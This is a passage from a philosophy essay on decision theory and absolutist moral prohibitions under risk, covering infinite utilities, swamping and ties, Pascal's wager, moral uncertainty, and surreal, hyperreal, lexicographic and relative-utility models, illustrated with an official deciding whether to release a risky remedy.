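D < −(1 − p)/p.

If she refuses a 1% risk, D must be below −99. If she refuses a risk of one in a million, D must be below −999,999. The limit is finite for any particular risk p above zero, but it falls without bound as p approaches 0. So no real value of D is low enough for her to refuse every risk, however small.

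For instance, if D = −1,000,000, she refuses to release the remedy when the risk is one in a million. But when the risk is one in ten million, releasing it has an expected utility of about 0.9, so she releases it.

Refusing every risk conflicts with the continuity axiom. Lehmann, in *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization*, states the axiom in a form that makes the conflict easy to find. If p is better than q and q is better than r (these letters now stand for options), there must be

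- a mixture of p and r that is better than q, and
- a mixture of p and r that is worse than q.

Each mixture must give both p and r a probability above zero. For the official, p is the harmless cure, q is withholding the remedy and r is the killing. She meets the second requirement, since she ranks many risky remedies below withholding, but she violates the first because she ranks no remedy with any chance of killing above it. She is also not indifferent at any level of risk, since she prefers releasing the remedy at zero risk and withholding it at any higher risk.

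Lehmann's own example violates the other requirement, continuity. A patient will die within weeks unless he has an operation, which will either give him a long and happy life or kill him on the table. He might think a long life so much better than a few weeks that he would choose the operation at any chance of success above zero. Lehmann doesn't object to patients who would refuse if the chance were tiny enough, but he denies that this patient is irrational. If he is right, violating continuity doesn't by itself show that the official is irrational either. Smith also finds it far from obvious that a moral ranking must satisfy continuity, since many people would never risk a severe harm for a minor benefit.

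It is less clear how many absolutists refuse every risk. Peterson cites Nozick as claiming that even a slight probability of violating someone's rights violates them. But the sentence Peterson quotes, which begins "Imposing how slight a probability of a harm", is a question in Nozick's book, and Nozick then considers probability cutoffs that vary with the severity of the harm. An absolutist who allows some cutoff is not committed to a D below every real number.

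### Benefits without limit

Unlimited benefits can also make an infinite penalty necessary, even when the official knows exactly what each remedy will do. Suppose every cured headache adds 1 to the value of releasing a remedy, and killing someone subtracts a fixed penalty K. The official would then release a remedy that kills one person if it cured more than K headaches, so the prohibition isn't absolute. Even a penalty of a trillion amounts to about 125 headaches for each person alive, which many people could reach in a lifetime. A larger finite penalty only raises the threshold. As Smith explains, if each headache counts for a constant amount, standard expected utility theory can make a death worse than any number of headaches only by giving it infinite disutility.

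Unlike the problem of refusing every risk, this one arises because the finite benefits are unbounded, meaning there is no limit to how large they can get. Lehmann uses an argument by Robert Aumann to distinguish unbounded from infinite utilities. If utilities were unbounded, then for any chance of success, however small, some prize would be good enough to justify gambling a long and happy life for it, with death if the gamble failed. Aumann thought this unreasonable and concluded that utilities must be bounded. Lehmann replies that the argument does not count against infinite utilities as such. If a long and happy life has infinite utility and nothing is better, no prize is worth gambling it for.

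The official could therefore keep her penalty finite and limit the benefits instead. In *Absolutism and its Limits*, Hawthorne, Isaacs and Littlejohn find this more promising than making lives infinitely more important than minor ailments. That would mean no number of ailments could outweigh even the smallest risk to a life, which they consider untenable. *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (2019) also argues that absolutists can answer their critics within orthodox expected utility theory.

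But the numbers are now cardinal, so Smith's objection that different people's headaches get different values is a serious one. With b/(1 + b), curing the first headache is worth ½ and curing the thousandth is worth about one millionth, which is absurd if both patients are in the same pain.

A gentler curve makes the difference much smaller. If the curve is b/(s + b) and s is a trillion, the eight-billionth headache still counts for about 98% as much as the first. The official would then value almost equally all the patients she could actually treat in one release. The benefits never reach 1, so a penalty of 1 for killing is still enough. But the objection still applies to her principle, which covers any number of headaches, because beyond some point each further headache counts for almost nothing.

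Limiting the benefits also has the awkward consequence that the value of curing someone depends on how many other people have already been cured. Suppose curing a toothache has a fixed value, and curing two headaches is worth slightly more. If a trillion headaches have already been cured elsewhere, curing two more is worth only about a quarter as much, so the official should cure the toothache instead, even though her choice doesn't affect any of the people already cured.

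This violates Separability, the principle that when we compare two outcomes we may ignore anyone whose welfare and existence are the same in both. Barrington argues that, given some modest further assumptions, a view must violate Separability if it holds that an important good outweighs any amount of a trivial one. Assigning −∞ to every death doesn't avoid the problem, since one unpreventable death elsewhere would put all of the official's options at −∞.

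*Modelling the moral dimension of decisions* argues that standard decision theory can accommodate plausible versions of non-consequentialist theories, but others less easily. Limiting the benefits helps it accommodate an absolutist official who would never knowingly release a deadly remedy but accepts some small risks. This doesn't help with an official who refuses every risk, even if the benefit is never worth more than 0.001, because D would have to be below −0.001 × (1 − p)/p for every p above zero, and these limits also fall without end as p approaches zero.

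## What paradoxes follow when infinite utilities meet probabilities?

An official who refuses every risk of killing, however small, needs a penalty below every real number, and −∞ is the obvious candidate. Suppose she assigns −∞ to a death, 1 to a harmless cure and 0 to withholding the remedy. Since any positive probability multiplied by −∞ is −∞, a remedy that kills with probability 0.001 and one that kills with probability 0.999 both have an expected utility of −∞. An almost certainly harmless remedy therefore ties with an almost certainly deadly one. Philosophers call this swamping, meaning that the infinite term determines the total however small its probability. If a death had a utility of −999 instead, the two remedies would score 0 and −998.

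The number of deaths doesn't affect the expected utility either. A 0.1% chance of killing one person has the same expected utility as the certainty of killing a hundred.

### When every option ties

These ties cause no problem as long as withholding carries no risk. Withholding then scores 0 and every risky action scores −∞, so the official withholds, as she wanted.

But suppose she can't leave the stock on a shelf. If she withholds the remedy, she has to send it to an incinerator, and there is a one-in-a-billion chance that the lorry runs somebody over. If her prohibition covers every death she causes, her options look like this:

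| Option | Chance of causing a death | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold and incinerate | 1 in a billion | −∞ |
| Release the safer remedy | 0.1% | −∞ |
| Release the dangerous remedy | 99.9% | −∞ |
| Release a batch that kills a hundred people | 100% | −∞ |

All the options tie for the highest expected utility, so an official who maximises expected utility may choose any of them, including the last. She assigned killing a utility of −∞ because she thought it was never permissible, but maximising expected utility with that assignment permits any killing.

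In Smith's example, a patient will die without treatment. Three drugs would cure him, but each might cause a fatal reaction, with a probability of 0.2 for the first drug, 0.01 for the second and 0.00000001 for the third. The doctor should obviously use the third. But if a death has infinite disutility, all three drugs have the same expected utility as leaving the patient untreated.

The change from one verdict to the other is also very abrupt. Withholding is the official's only permissible option when it has no risk, but all four options are permissible when it has a risk of one in a billion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states a version of the continuity axiom that excludes this, by which an impermissible option would still be impermissible if the probabilities were very slightly different.

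The natural reply is that she should break the tie by choosing whichever option is least likely to kill. That gives sensible answers for both the official and the doctor. But if nearly everything anyone does has some chance of killing, nearly every choice is a tie and has to be settled by the tie-breaking rule instead of the infinite utility function.

A rule that selects the highest expected utility always selects something, even if the highest is −∞, so it permits too much in the doctor's tie. Smith calls this the problem of permissiveness. Some philosophers would instead describe the tie as a moral dilemma in which every drug is wrong, but Smith follows Lee-Stronach, who defends lexical priorities in *Moral priorities under risk* (2018), in rejecting that description.

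When a perfectly safe option exists, the opposite problem appears, which Lee-Stronach calls the problem of risk. Suppose your friend feels a headache coming on, and you could drive to the pharmacy for painkillers. There is perhaps one chance in a hundred million that you will kill somebody on the way, a risk most people take without hesitating. But if staying at home is risk-free, the drive scores −∞ and staying at home scores a small negative number, so you must not go, even if the painkillers are for a million friends.

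### The case against absolutism

In 2006, Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raised the problem that uncertainty poses for absolutists. In their example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to stop him is to shoot him. He may be doing it on purpose, or he may have no idea. Suppose that you may kill a culpable attacker to save others, but must never kill someone who endangers them innocently. If wrongly killing an innocent person has a utility of −∞, then any chance that the skier is innocent gives shooting him an expected utility of −∞. You must then let the ten people die even if you are 99.9% sure that he is trying to murder them.

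*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Smith and Jackson, 2006) assumes that an absolutist would think it wrong to shoot an innocent skier. *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer, 2010) points out that many absolutists would deny this, and uses criminal punishment as the example instead. Elizabeth Anscombe held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish someone for a crime he did not commit. No trial establishes guilt with certainty, so if any chance of innocence makes punishment wrong, courts may never punish anyone.

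Huemer's other example is Kant's view that one must always keep one's promises. Whatever you are about to do, there is a tiny chance that you once promised not to do it and have forgotten. If any chance of breaking a promise makes an act wrong, then every act is wrong. As in the official's case, every option scores −∞, however small its risk. Here that score is taken to make an act wrong, whereas the official's options were all permissible because an act counted as right whenever no alternative scored higher.

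Huemer's argument doesn't need infinite numbers. He assumes only that some reason against acting outweighs any amount of a lesser good when the agent is certain that the reason applies, and then asks what she should do when she isn't certain. She could refuse all risk, which is what a utility of −∞ implies when a safe option exists. She could apply the prohibition only at a probability of exactly 1, but then it would forbid almost nothing. Setting a limit somewhere between 0 and 1 has its own problems. The argument also assumes that, given our evidence, almost any contingent proposition has some probability above zero. Anyone who thinks people are often completely certain of ordinary facts will be less worried.

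Colyvan, Cox and Steele's *Modelling the moral dimension of decisions* is less critical of absolutism. It examines whether decision theory is biased towards consequentialism, so if decision theory can't model a moral theory, the fault may lie in decision theory rather than in the moral theory. According to Smith, all three works reach infinity by assuming that every headache counts for the same amount. An absolutist can reject that assumption by limiting the total value of the headaches.

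Barrington thinks that absolutism is coherent, and that most ordinary people would express it if asked how much pleasure would justify killing an innocent person. If he is right, it should be possible to model absolutism. The ties then show only that −∞ is a bad model of absolutism, not that absolutism is false.

### Prohibitions on intentions

Absolutists can also keep −∞ out of most sums by prohibiting only something that agents can be sure they are not doing. The doctrine of double effect prohibits intentionally harming innocent people, but sometimes allows harm that the agent foresees and does not intend. A military pilot can't be sure that his bombs will kill no civilians, but he may be sure that he doesn't intend them to. If so, his probability of breaking the prohibition is exactly 0, and the infinite term disappears.

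This would certainly remove the official's ties, since she doesn't intend anyone to die whether she releases the remedy or sends the lorry. But she wouldn't intend a death even if the remedy were certain to kill, because the death is a side effect of curing headaches. A prohibition on intentional killing might therefore not cover her case at all.

Jackson and Smith doubt that people can be certain of their own intentions, because some may be unconscious. Huemer thinks absolutists can avoid this problem by prohibiting only conscious intentions to harm. His own objection is that someone can know exactly what he intends to do to another person without knowing whether that person is innocent. Innocence matters because most people who accept the doctrine think it is sometimes permissible to harm a guilty attacker intentionally. The chance that the person is innocent then brings back the infinite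 term.

Huemer would give up infinite weights. If the certainty of doing some wrong gives a reason of finite weight W against an action, then a probability p of doing it gives a reason of weight pW. Suppose it would take ten billion cured headaches to justify a killing. A 0.1% chance of killing then requires ten million, and a 99.9% chance requires 9.99 billion. The sums are easy, the safer remedy beats the dangerous one, and a tiny risk from a lorry hardly matters. But an official who reasons this way would release a remedy that was certain to kill if it cured enough headaches, so she isn't an absolutist. Huemer says it is unclear what evidence supports absolutism over this moderate position. An absolutist would presumably point to her judgement about cases where killing is certain, which a puzzle about risky cases doesn't obviously undermine.

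### Pascal's wager

Positive infinities have the mirror-image problem. Blaise Pascal argued that everyone should wager that God exists, which in practice means living in the way most likely to bring about belief. Let q be the probability that God exists. If God exists, wagering brings infinite happiness, and every other result is finite. The expected utility of wagering is then

q × (+∞) + (1 − q) × (a finite number) = +∞,

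for any q above zero. If never wagering has a finite expected utility, wagering is better, however unlikely God's existence is.

Antony Duff in 1986 and Alan Hájek in 2003 objected that wagering is not the only way to get an infinite expected utility. Tossing a coin and wagering only if it lands heads is exactly as good as wagering, because half of +∞ is still +∞. The same is true of buying a lottery ticket and wagering only if it wins. This is known as the mixed-strategy objection, because a mixed strategy is a deliberately random choice between options, but the objection doesn't depend on the randomness being deliberate. If you open a beer and think no more about God, there is still some chance that you will end up wagering one day, so opening the beer also has an expected utility of +∞.

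So even if every premise of Pascal's argument is true, wagering only ties for best with practically every other action. The infinite utility that makes his conclusion independent of q also gives those other actions infinite expected utility.

One reply is that someone whose coin lands tails faces Pascal's argument again, so she should keep tossing until it lands heads and will almost certainly end up wagering. But after the coin lands tails, going for a beer also has an expected utility of +∞, so comparing expected utilities gives her no reason to toss again.

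A better reply is to choose whatever makes the infinite reward most likely. This is very plausible, but it is an extra rule, like the official's rule of choosing the option least likely to kill. (With richer infinite numbers, half an infinite reward can be worth less than the whole of it, and the extra rule is unnecessary.)

Bostrom (2011), in *Infinite Ethics*, questions whether people have infinitely strong preferences at all. He accepts that someone who did want heaven infinitely should give up any finite pleasure for a slightly better chance of it, at least if there were no chance of an infinite good without wagering, a condition Duff and Hájek deny. But if most people would reject the wager on reflection, this may show that they don't value heaven infinitely. Absolutists can't say this as easily, because they introduced the infinite value themselves to represent a principle they accept.

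Huemer describes a version of the problem about charity. Derek Parfit suggested that no amount of lower-quality benefit could make up for losing one of the best things in life, such as Mozart's music. Paying for almost anyone's artistic training has some chance of producing a masterpiece. If any such chance takes priority over improving lives that are barely worth living, all charitable money should go to the arts. But if a masterpiece has utility +∞, giving to a poverty charity also has infinite expected utility, because someone it helps might write a great symphony. So does keeping the money, because a neighbour might produce a masterpiece anyway. Funding art schools, relieving poverty and keeping the money therefore all have the same expected utility.

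### Six coin flips

Chen and Rubio (2020), in *Surreal Decisions*, use six simple gambles to show where the extended reals go wrong. Each gamble depends on one toss of a coin, which may be biased:

| Gamble | Chance of heads | Heads | Tails | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinity or Something | 50% | +∞ | 10,000 | +∞ |
| Infinity or Nothing | 50% | +∞ | 0 | +∞ |
| Infinity or Bust | 50% | +∞ | −10,000 | +∞ |
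| Biased Positive Infinity | 90% | +∞ | −∞ | undefined |
| Fair Infinity | 50% | +∞ | −∞ | undefined |
| Biased Negative Infinity | 10% | +∞ | −∞ | undefined |

Infinity or Something, Infinity or Nothing and Infinity or Bust all tie. But Infinity or Something is clearly the best. It yields the same utility as the other two if the coin lands heads and more if it lands tails, so nobody could regret choosing it. In decision theory terms, it weakly dominates the others. Infinity or Nothing likewise weakly dominates Infinity or Bust.

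The ties also violate the usual strict form of the independence axiom. A prize of 10,000 is better than nothing, so replacing nothing with 10,000 on tails should make a gamble better. The ties still satisfy the weaker requirement that such a replacement never makes a gamble worse.

Chen and Rubio also think that, among gambles involving both infinities, a 90% chance of the infinite good is obviously better than a 50% chance, which is better than a 10% chance. But in the extended reals, each gamble's expected utility is (+∞) + (−∞), which is undefined. Expected utility therefore can't rank these gambles, even as equal, against one another or against refusing to play.

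Undefined sums are a bigger problem for the official than ties. If she assigns +∞ to saving a life and −∞ to taking one, a medicine with a 99.9999% chance of saving a patient and a 0.0001% chance of killing him has no defined expected utility, and neither does one with the percentages reversed. The earlier ties required only one of these infinities. If every action available to her has some chance of saving a life and some chance of taking one, she can't use expected utility to rank any of them, even as equal.

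Many decision theorists respond by banning infinite utilities, and orthodox theory already uses only real numbers. Chen and Rubio object that this fails for someone who would not trade one thing for any finite multiple of another. They think expected utility theory is fine but the extended reals are too crude for it, since a single symbol has to represent every infinite amount. The six gambles support at least the claim about the extended reals, because the ranking they consider obvious is easy to state in words.

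### A small doubt about morality

An official may also be uncertain about morality itself. Suppose a remedy is certain to kill one person but would cure ten billion headaches. She is 99.9% confident in a theory on which the cures outweigh the death, and 0.1% confident in a theory that absolutely prohibits killing.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend a rule for such cases in *Moral Uncertainty*, which is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. Choiceworthiness is how strong the reasons for an option are according to a theory. The rule treats theories like the possible outcomes of a gamble, multiplying the choiceworthiness of an option on each theory by the agent's credence in that theory and adding up the results. If releasing the remedy has a choiceworthiness of 1,000 on the first theory and −∞ on the absolutist one, it scores

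0.999 × 1,000 + 0.001 × (−∞) = −∞.

Withholding has a finite score on both theories, so she must withhold. This result depends on a theory she almost completely rejects, and it would be the same if her credence in that theory were one in a trillion. In the seventeenth century, Jansenist theologians reached a similar conclusion without using infinite numbers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, they held that one ought to avoid actions with even a small probability of being wrong, while more permissive Jesuits allowed an action if the principle permitting it was at least as probable as the principle forbidding it.

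Now suppose she also gives a little credence to a theory on which it is absolutely wrong to leave people in pain when one holds the cure. Withholding the cure then also scores −∞, so the two options tie, even if she gives 10% credence to one absolute theory and one in a million to the other. If each theory also assigns +∞ to obeying its own prohibition, both options have undefined scores. In either case, she can't use the rule to choose between them.

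A theory with finite stakes can also dominate in this way. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) describes a firefighting robot that can attend to only one of two rooms. The robot can see a collapsed person in the right room. The left room is shut, and there is a 50% chance that its four residents are inside. The robot has 99% credence in a utilitarian theory, which favours the left room because the expected number of people saved there is two. It has 1% credence in a theory with a very strong duty to rescue someone in plain danger, which favours the right room.

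| | Utilitarian theory (99%) | Duty theory (1%) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

The robot goes right, as the duty theory recommends, even though that theory has only 1% credence. With these finite utilities, going right scores higher only if the credence in the duty theory is above 1 in 9,001. If the duty theory instead gave −∞ to leaving the collapsed person and a finite number to saving him, the robot would go right at any positive credence in that theory.

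Szabo and colleagues propose replacing the average with a median. Each option gets the middle one of its scores, weighted by credence, so the left room gets −1, the right room gets −2, and the robot goes left. They prove that under this rule a low-credence theory never dominates the choice. They also consider a trimmed mean, which drops the most extreme scores before averaging and gives partial protection. The median also works with infinite scores, because −∞ affects the middle score no more than any other low number does.

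The median can ignore a large risk of serious wrong. If the official is 51% confident that releasing the remedy is slightly better than withholding it, and 49% confident that releasing it is murder, the median favours release. With only two theories, using the median means following the more probable one, a view known as "My Favorite Theory". The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that this is reckless when the act is a terrible wrong under the less probable theory. The official therefore needs a rule that gives weight to a 49% chance of murder without letting a 0.1% chance settle the choice, and neither the average with −∞ nor the median does this.

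Brian Weatherson, Elizabeth Harman and Brian Hedden would deny that she needs any such rule. They think that what she ought to do depends on the true moral principles and her beliefs about the non-moral facts, but not on how probable she finds each moral theory. This view stops one theory from swamping the others, but it doesn't help someone trying to work out which principles are true. If the absolutist theory is true, she also still faces all the earlier problems about risky remedies.

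The most promising reply is to question the use of −∞. A Kantian theory classifies actions as permissible or impermissible, and it needn't imply that a killing is infinitely worse than a headache on the utilitarian's scale. When outcomes are certain, a function that assigns −2 to a killing represents the same prohibition as one that assigns −∞. But the two functions have very different effects when the official averages either one with another theory's. The absolutist's verdicts about killings that are certain to occur don't determine which number to use, so the absolutist theory may dominate the average only because of how it was represented.

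This reply leaves her without a number to put into the sum. Some philosophers propose rescaling each theory so that all have equal influence, for instance by equalising the variance of their scores. That can't work for a theory whose scores include −∞, since dividing −∞ by any positive number leaves it unchanged. Others use only each theory's ranking of the options and combine the rankings by something like a vote. Voting avoids infinity, but it discards the information that the act is a terrible wrong according to one of the theories.

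### Infinite totals from finite parts

Infinity can also enter a decision when no single outcome has infinite value. In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and pays the player 2ⁿ dollars if that takes n tosses. Half of all games pay only $2, and three quarters pay no more than $4. But the expected payment is

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which has no finite total. Someone who maximises expected money should therefore give up any finite sum to play once. A remedy could have the same structure, curing 2ⁿ headaches with probability ½ⁿ. If the official counts every headache equally and gives killing a finite penalty, she should release this remedy even if it is certain to kill. If she gives killing −∞, she withholds it, but a version that only might kill then has an undefined expected utility. Limiting the total value of the cures solves both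 problems, because the expected value can't exceed the limit.

Bostrom's *Infinite Ethics* concerns a different problem, in which the world already contains infinite value before anyone acts. Cosmologists think the universe may well be infinite, and the kind of infinite universe they describe would contain infinitely many happy people and infinitely many unhappy ones. In standard arithmetic, adding a finite amount to an infinite total leaves it unchanged. Preventing a famine would then be no better than causing one, on any theory that ranks actions by the total value of the world. Denying that one has infinite preferences worked against Pascal but doesn't help here, because the infinite total comes from adding up ordinary finite lives. An official whose penalty applies only to her own killings would keep her prohibition in such a world, but she would lose her reason to cure headaches if she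 measures benefits by their effect on the world's total happiness.

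## Do richer number systems remove the paradoxes?

The ties between safe and deadly remedies arise because, in the extended reals, half of −∞ is still −∞, and so is −∞ plus any benefit. An official who wants an infinite penalty without the ties needs an infinity that changes when she halves it or adds to it. *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* explains the two main ways to get one. Utilities can be ordered lists of real numbers or single numbers from a system that includes infinite numbers.

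### Utilities as ordered lists

We can give each outcome two numbers, one for killing and one for benefit. Withholding the remedy is (0, 0), a harmless cure is (0, b), and a cure that kills one person is (−1, b). The pair with the higher first number ranks higher, and the second numbers matter only if the first are equal. Mathematicians call this a lexicographic order because dictionaries order words the same way.

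For a lottery, average each entry separately. The headaches go away whether or not somebody dies, so releasing the remedy gives

p × (−1, b) + (1 − p) × (0, b) = (−p, b).

A remedy with a 0.1% risk gets (−0.001, b) and one with a 99.9% risk gets (−0.999, b), so they no longer tie. Both rank below withholding, as does every remedy with any risk. No real-valued function can represent this ranking, but two real numbers per option are enough.

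Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that the method is general. If someone's preferences between lotteries satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence, but not necessarily continuity, then expected utility theory still holds, except that the utilities are lexicographically ordered lists (as summarised in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025). A list can have any number of entries, even infinitely many.

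An example shows why independence survives. Suppose A ranks above B, and their lists first differ at the third entry. If A and B are each mixed with the same option C, with probability one half, the first two entries still agree, and the third differs in the same direction by half as much. The mixture with A therefore ranks above the mixture with B. If utilities could be −∞ or +∞, mixing could remove the difference.

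Continuity fails, as it must for an official who refuses every risk, but this may not be a serious problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager*, Alan Hájek argued in 1997 that rational preferences need not be continuous.

The length of the list depends on the person's preferences. *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* sorts the intervals between a person's options into classes that account for the levels of the list. For example, an official needs three entries if she thinks that no number of headaches justifies deafening somebody and that no amount of deafness justifies a killing.

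### Hyperreal utilities

Lehmann's patient will die within weeks without an operation, and would choose to have it at any chance of success above zero. Suppose a few more weeks of life are worth 1, death on the operating table is worth 0, and a long and happy life is worth H, an infinite number. An operation that succeeds with probability λ is then worth λH, which is greater than 1 for every positive real λ.

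H comes from the hyperreal numbers, which Abraham Robinson used to put infinitesimals on a sound footing. The hyperreals include the real numbers, infinite numbers larger than every real number, and infinitesimals, which are closer to zero than any nonzero real number. The ordinary rules of algebra apply to all of them. So H + 1 can't equal H, because subtracting H from both sides would give 1 = 0. H/2 can't equal H either, because then H would be 0. H − H is 0. If one surgeon offers a 50% chance of success and another a 90% chance, the operations are worth H/2 and 0.9H, so the patient can tell that the second is better. Herzberg (2011), in *Hyperreal Expected Utilities and Pascal's Wager*, proves a hyperreal version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

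Lehmann, however, ranks one positive number above another only if the difference is more than an infinitesimal fraction of the larger one. H + 1 and H therefore tie, although H + 1 is larger in the usual ordering. H/2 still ranks below H.

Lehmann defends this with two lotteries that offer the same chance of a week in Hawaii, one of which also gives the losers a free magazine. Independence requires everyone who would like the magazine to prefer that lottery, but someone thinking only about Hawaii might not care, and Lehmann sees nothing irrational in that.

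This is reasonable for magazines but works badly for the official. If she extends the rule to negative utilities, two remedies that each have a 0.1% risk of killing someone will tie, even if one cures a million headaches and the other cures none. She should use the ordinary order, which ranks the one that cures the headaches higher.

### Surreal utilities

Chen and Rubio use the surreal numbers, a system that the mathematician John Conway built from almost nothing. Each new number lies between two sets of earlier numbers, a left set below it and a right set above it:

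- With both sets empty, the number is 0.
- With 0 on the left and nothing on the right, it is 1.
- With 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, all on the left, and nothing on the right, it is ω (omega), which is larger than every whole number.
- With the same left set and ω on the right, it is ω − 1, which is also larger than every whole number but smaller than ω.
- With 0 on the left and 1, ½, ¼ and so on, on the right, it is 1/ω, an infinitesimal.

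In the surreal numbers, as in the hyperreals, ω/2 is less than ω, ω + 1 is greater than ω, and ω − ω is 0. This gives Chen and Rubio's six coin gambles the values they should have. It also answers the mixed-strategy objection to Pascal, because tossing a coin to decide whether to wager halves the infinite term. Their theory covers only gambles with finitely many outcomes, so it doesn't solve the St Petersburg game.

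Chen and Rubio also prove a version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Unlike Hausner, they keep a continuity axiom, but they allow the probabilities in it to be surreal. Suppose the official assigns −ω to a death, 1 to a harmless cure and 0 to withholding. She is indifferent between releasing and withholding when

(1 − p) − pω = 0, which means p = 1/(ω + 1).

This probability is infinitesimal, so she still refuses every risk that is a positive real number.

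To show what an infinitesimal probability could mean, Chen and Rubio describe Rene, who gets a free ticket in a fair lottery with infinitely many tickets and a prize of $10. She would rather have the ticket than not, but she wouldn't pay anything for it. Her probability of winning must therefore be above zero but below every positive real number.

An official could also refuse infinitesimal risks. Chen and Rubio admit that such a preference violates their continuity axiom and that their theory can't represent it. Ordered lists can represent it, because a first entry of −1/ω is still below 0. In *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, Hájek (2003) stresses this difference between lists and surreal numbers.

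### The remedy case with omega

Let each killing subtract ω from the value of an outcome. The expected utility of releasing the remedy is then

p × (b − ω) + (1 − p) × b = b − pω.

Here are the official's four options again, including the lorry that might run somebody over on its way to the incinerator:

| Option | Chance of causing a death | With −∞ | With −ω |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold and incinerate | 1 in a billion | −∞ | −0.000000001ω |
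| Release the safer remedy | 0.1% | −∞ | b − 0.001ω |
| Release the dangerous remedy | 99.9% | −∞ | b − 0.999ω |
| Release a batch that kills a hundred people | 100% | −∞ | b − 100ω |

All four options now have different values, and she withholds without needing an extra rule to break ties. Smith's doctor, who has to choose among three drugs, each of which might kill the patient, can now pick the safest one.

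The undefined sums disappear too. If saving a life is worth ω and taking one is worth −ω, a medicine with a 99.9999% chance of saving the patient and a 0.0001% chance of killing him is worth 0.999998ω. With the percentages reversed, it is worth −0.999998ω. (This assumes that taking a life is exactly as bad as saving one is good, which many absolutists would deny.)

### Afraid to move

Now suppose that the official has to release one of two remedies. The first has a 0.09% chance of killing someone and cures nothing. The second has a 0.10% chance of killing someone and brings a benefit of a million. They are worth

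−0.0009ω and 1,000,000 − 0.001ω.

The first is better by 0.0001ω − 1,000,000, which is infinite, so she must release the useless remedy. She would have to do the same even if the risks differed by only one in a trillion trillion and the other remedy cured every headache on Earth. The benefit counts only when the two risks are exactly equal, which almost never happens with measured risks.

Ordered lists give the same result, since (−0.0009, 0) ranks above (−0.001, 1,000,000). Both methods give the probability of killing strict lexical priority over benefit, which most people would find far too cautious. The official could do anything under −∞ once every option was risky, but under −ω she has to choose the option least likely to kill, and the rest of her values hardly matter.

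If her prohibition covers every death she causes, it affects her whole life. She can't drive to work if cycling is less likely to kill a pedestrian, and she can't cycle if walking is safer still. If sitting in a chair carries the lowest risk, she has to stay there, whatever she leaves undone. If staying put were riskier, she would have to get up, but only to do whatever lowered the risk most.

She might treat tiny risks as infinitesimal. A risk of 3/ω subtracts exactly 3 from the value of releasing a remedy, so a benefit of 4 would outweigh it. Lehmann, in *Nonstandard numbers for qualitative decision making*, similarly treats the chance that a die lands on one of its edges as infinitesimal. His gambler thinks this chance is too small to affect a bet on a six, but he would still rather bet on all twelve edges than on one.

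It would be a mistake for the official to treat the risk from a lorry journey as infinitesimal, because that risk is a positive real number, however small. A billion times an infinitesimal is still an infinitesimal, but if a billion lorry journeys each have a one-in-a-billion chance of killing somebody, we should expect about one death.

Chen and Rubio treat the same insensitivity as a point in favour of infinite utilities. Their example is Theresa, who must choose between two gods, Odin and Ra, each offering an afterlife worth ω. She is 60% confident in Odin and 40% confident in Ra, so she chooses Odin, and no amount of money from the Cult of Ra could change her mind.

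Finite numbers could represent this choice if money had a limited value for her. If salvation is worth n, all the money in the world would have to be worth less than 0.2n. But if the difference between her two credences is only 1/n, all the money in the world must be worth less than one unit of utility. The smaller the difference, the less the money can be worth. Chen and Rubio find this psychology at least as implausible as one that puts no limit on the value of money.

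This is a good argument that Theresa's preferences require infinite utilities, but it doesn't show that a moral agent should have preferences like hers. Theresa turns down money for herself, whereas the official turns down relief for a million other people.

### Comparing options by ratios

Bartha (2007), in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*, avoids infinite numbers in a different way. He doesn't give each outcome a utility of its own. He asks how good A is relative to B, measured from a third outcome Z, the base-point, which is no better than either. With ordinary utilities this is a ratio of distances:

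U(A, B; Z) = (u(A) − u(Z)) / (u(B) − u(Z)).

The earlier utilities were −999 for a death, 0 for withholding and 1 for a harmless cure. With the death as the base-point, withholding is therefore worth 0.999 relative to the cure.

If someone's preferences aren't continuous, there may be no such utilities to divide, so Bartha defines the ratio using gambles. A is infinitely good relative to B if the person would give up B for a gamble that offers any chance of A, however small, and Z otherwise. He keeps the other axioms and proves that the relative utility of a gamble is the average of the relative utilities of its outcomes. His rule is to maximise expected utility relative to the best outcome.

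The official who refuses every risk prefers withholding to any gamble between the cure and a death, so withholding is worth 1 relative to the cure. A death is worth 0, so a remedy that kills with probability p scores 1 − p. The safer remedy scores 0.999, the dangerous one 0.001, and incinerating the stock 0.999999999. These scores all lie between 0 and 1, and the options no longer tie.

Bartha applies the method to several versions of Pascal's wager. With it, tossing a coin to decide whether to wager scores half as much as wagering. If rival gods offer equal infinite rewards, the best choice is to wager on the most probable god. Infinite rewards and infinite punishments can appear in the same problem without producing an undefined sum.

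The ratios can also hide differences that matter. A harmless cure and withholding both score 1 for the official, although she prefers the cure. If she could also release a deadly batch, Bartha would have her remove that option, because it is dominated, and repeat the calculation with withholding, the worst remaining outcome, as the base-point. The cure then scores 1 and withholding 0.

This second round doesn't always help. Suppose two remedies each have a 0.1% chance of killing someone, but in different circumstances, and one cures a million more headaches. Both score 0.999. Neither dominates the other, and a death is still the worst outcome, so repeating the calculation doesn't break the tie. Surreal numbers and ordered lists would both favour the remedy with more cures.

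Bartha suggests using relative utilities for moral preferences too, and his main illustration is Alex, who is being robbed by a highwayman and can flee or co-operate. The thief may be nasty or not, and fit or flabby:

| | Nasty and fit | Nasty and flabby | Not nasty, fit | Not nasty, flabby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flee | Brutal murder | Escape | Injury | Escape |
| Co-operate | Gentle murder | Gentle murder | No injury | No injury |

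If either kind of murder is worth −∞, the two options tie. In Bartha's version, both murders score 0 and everything else scores 1. Fleeing is then at least as good in every column and better in the second, so Alex should flee whatever the probabilities are.

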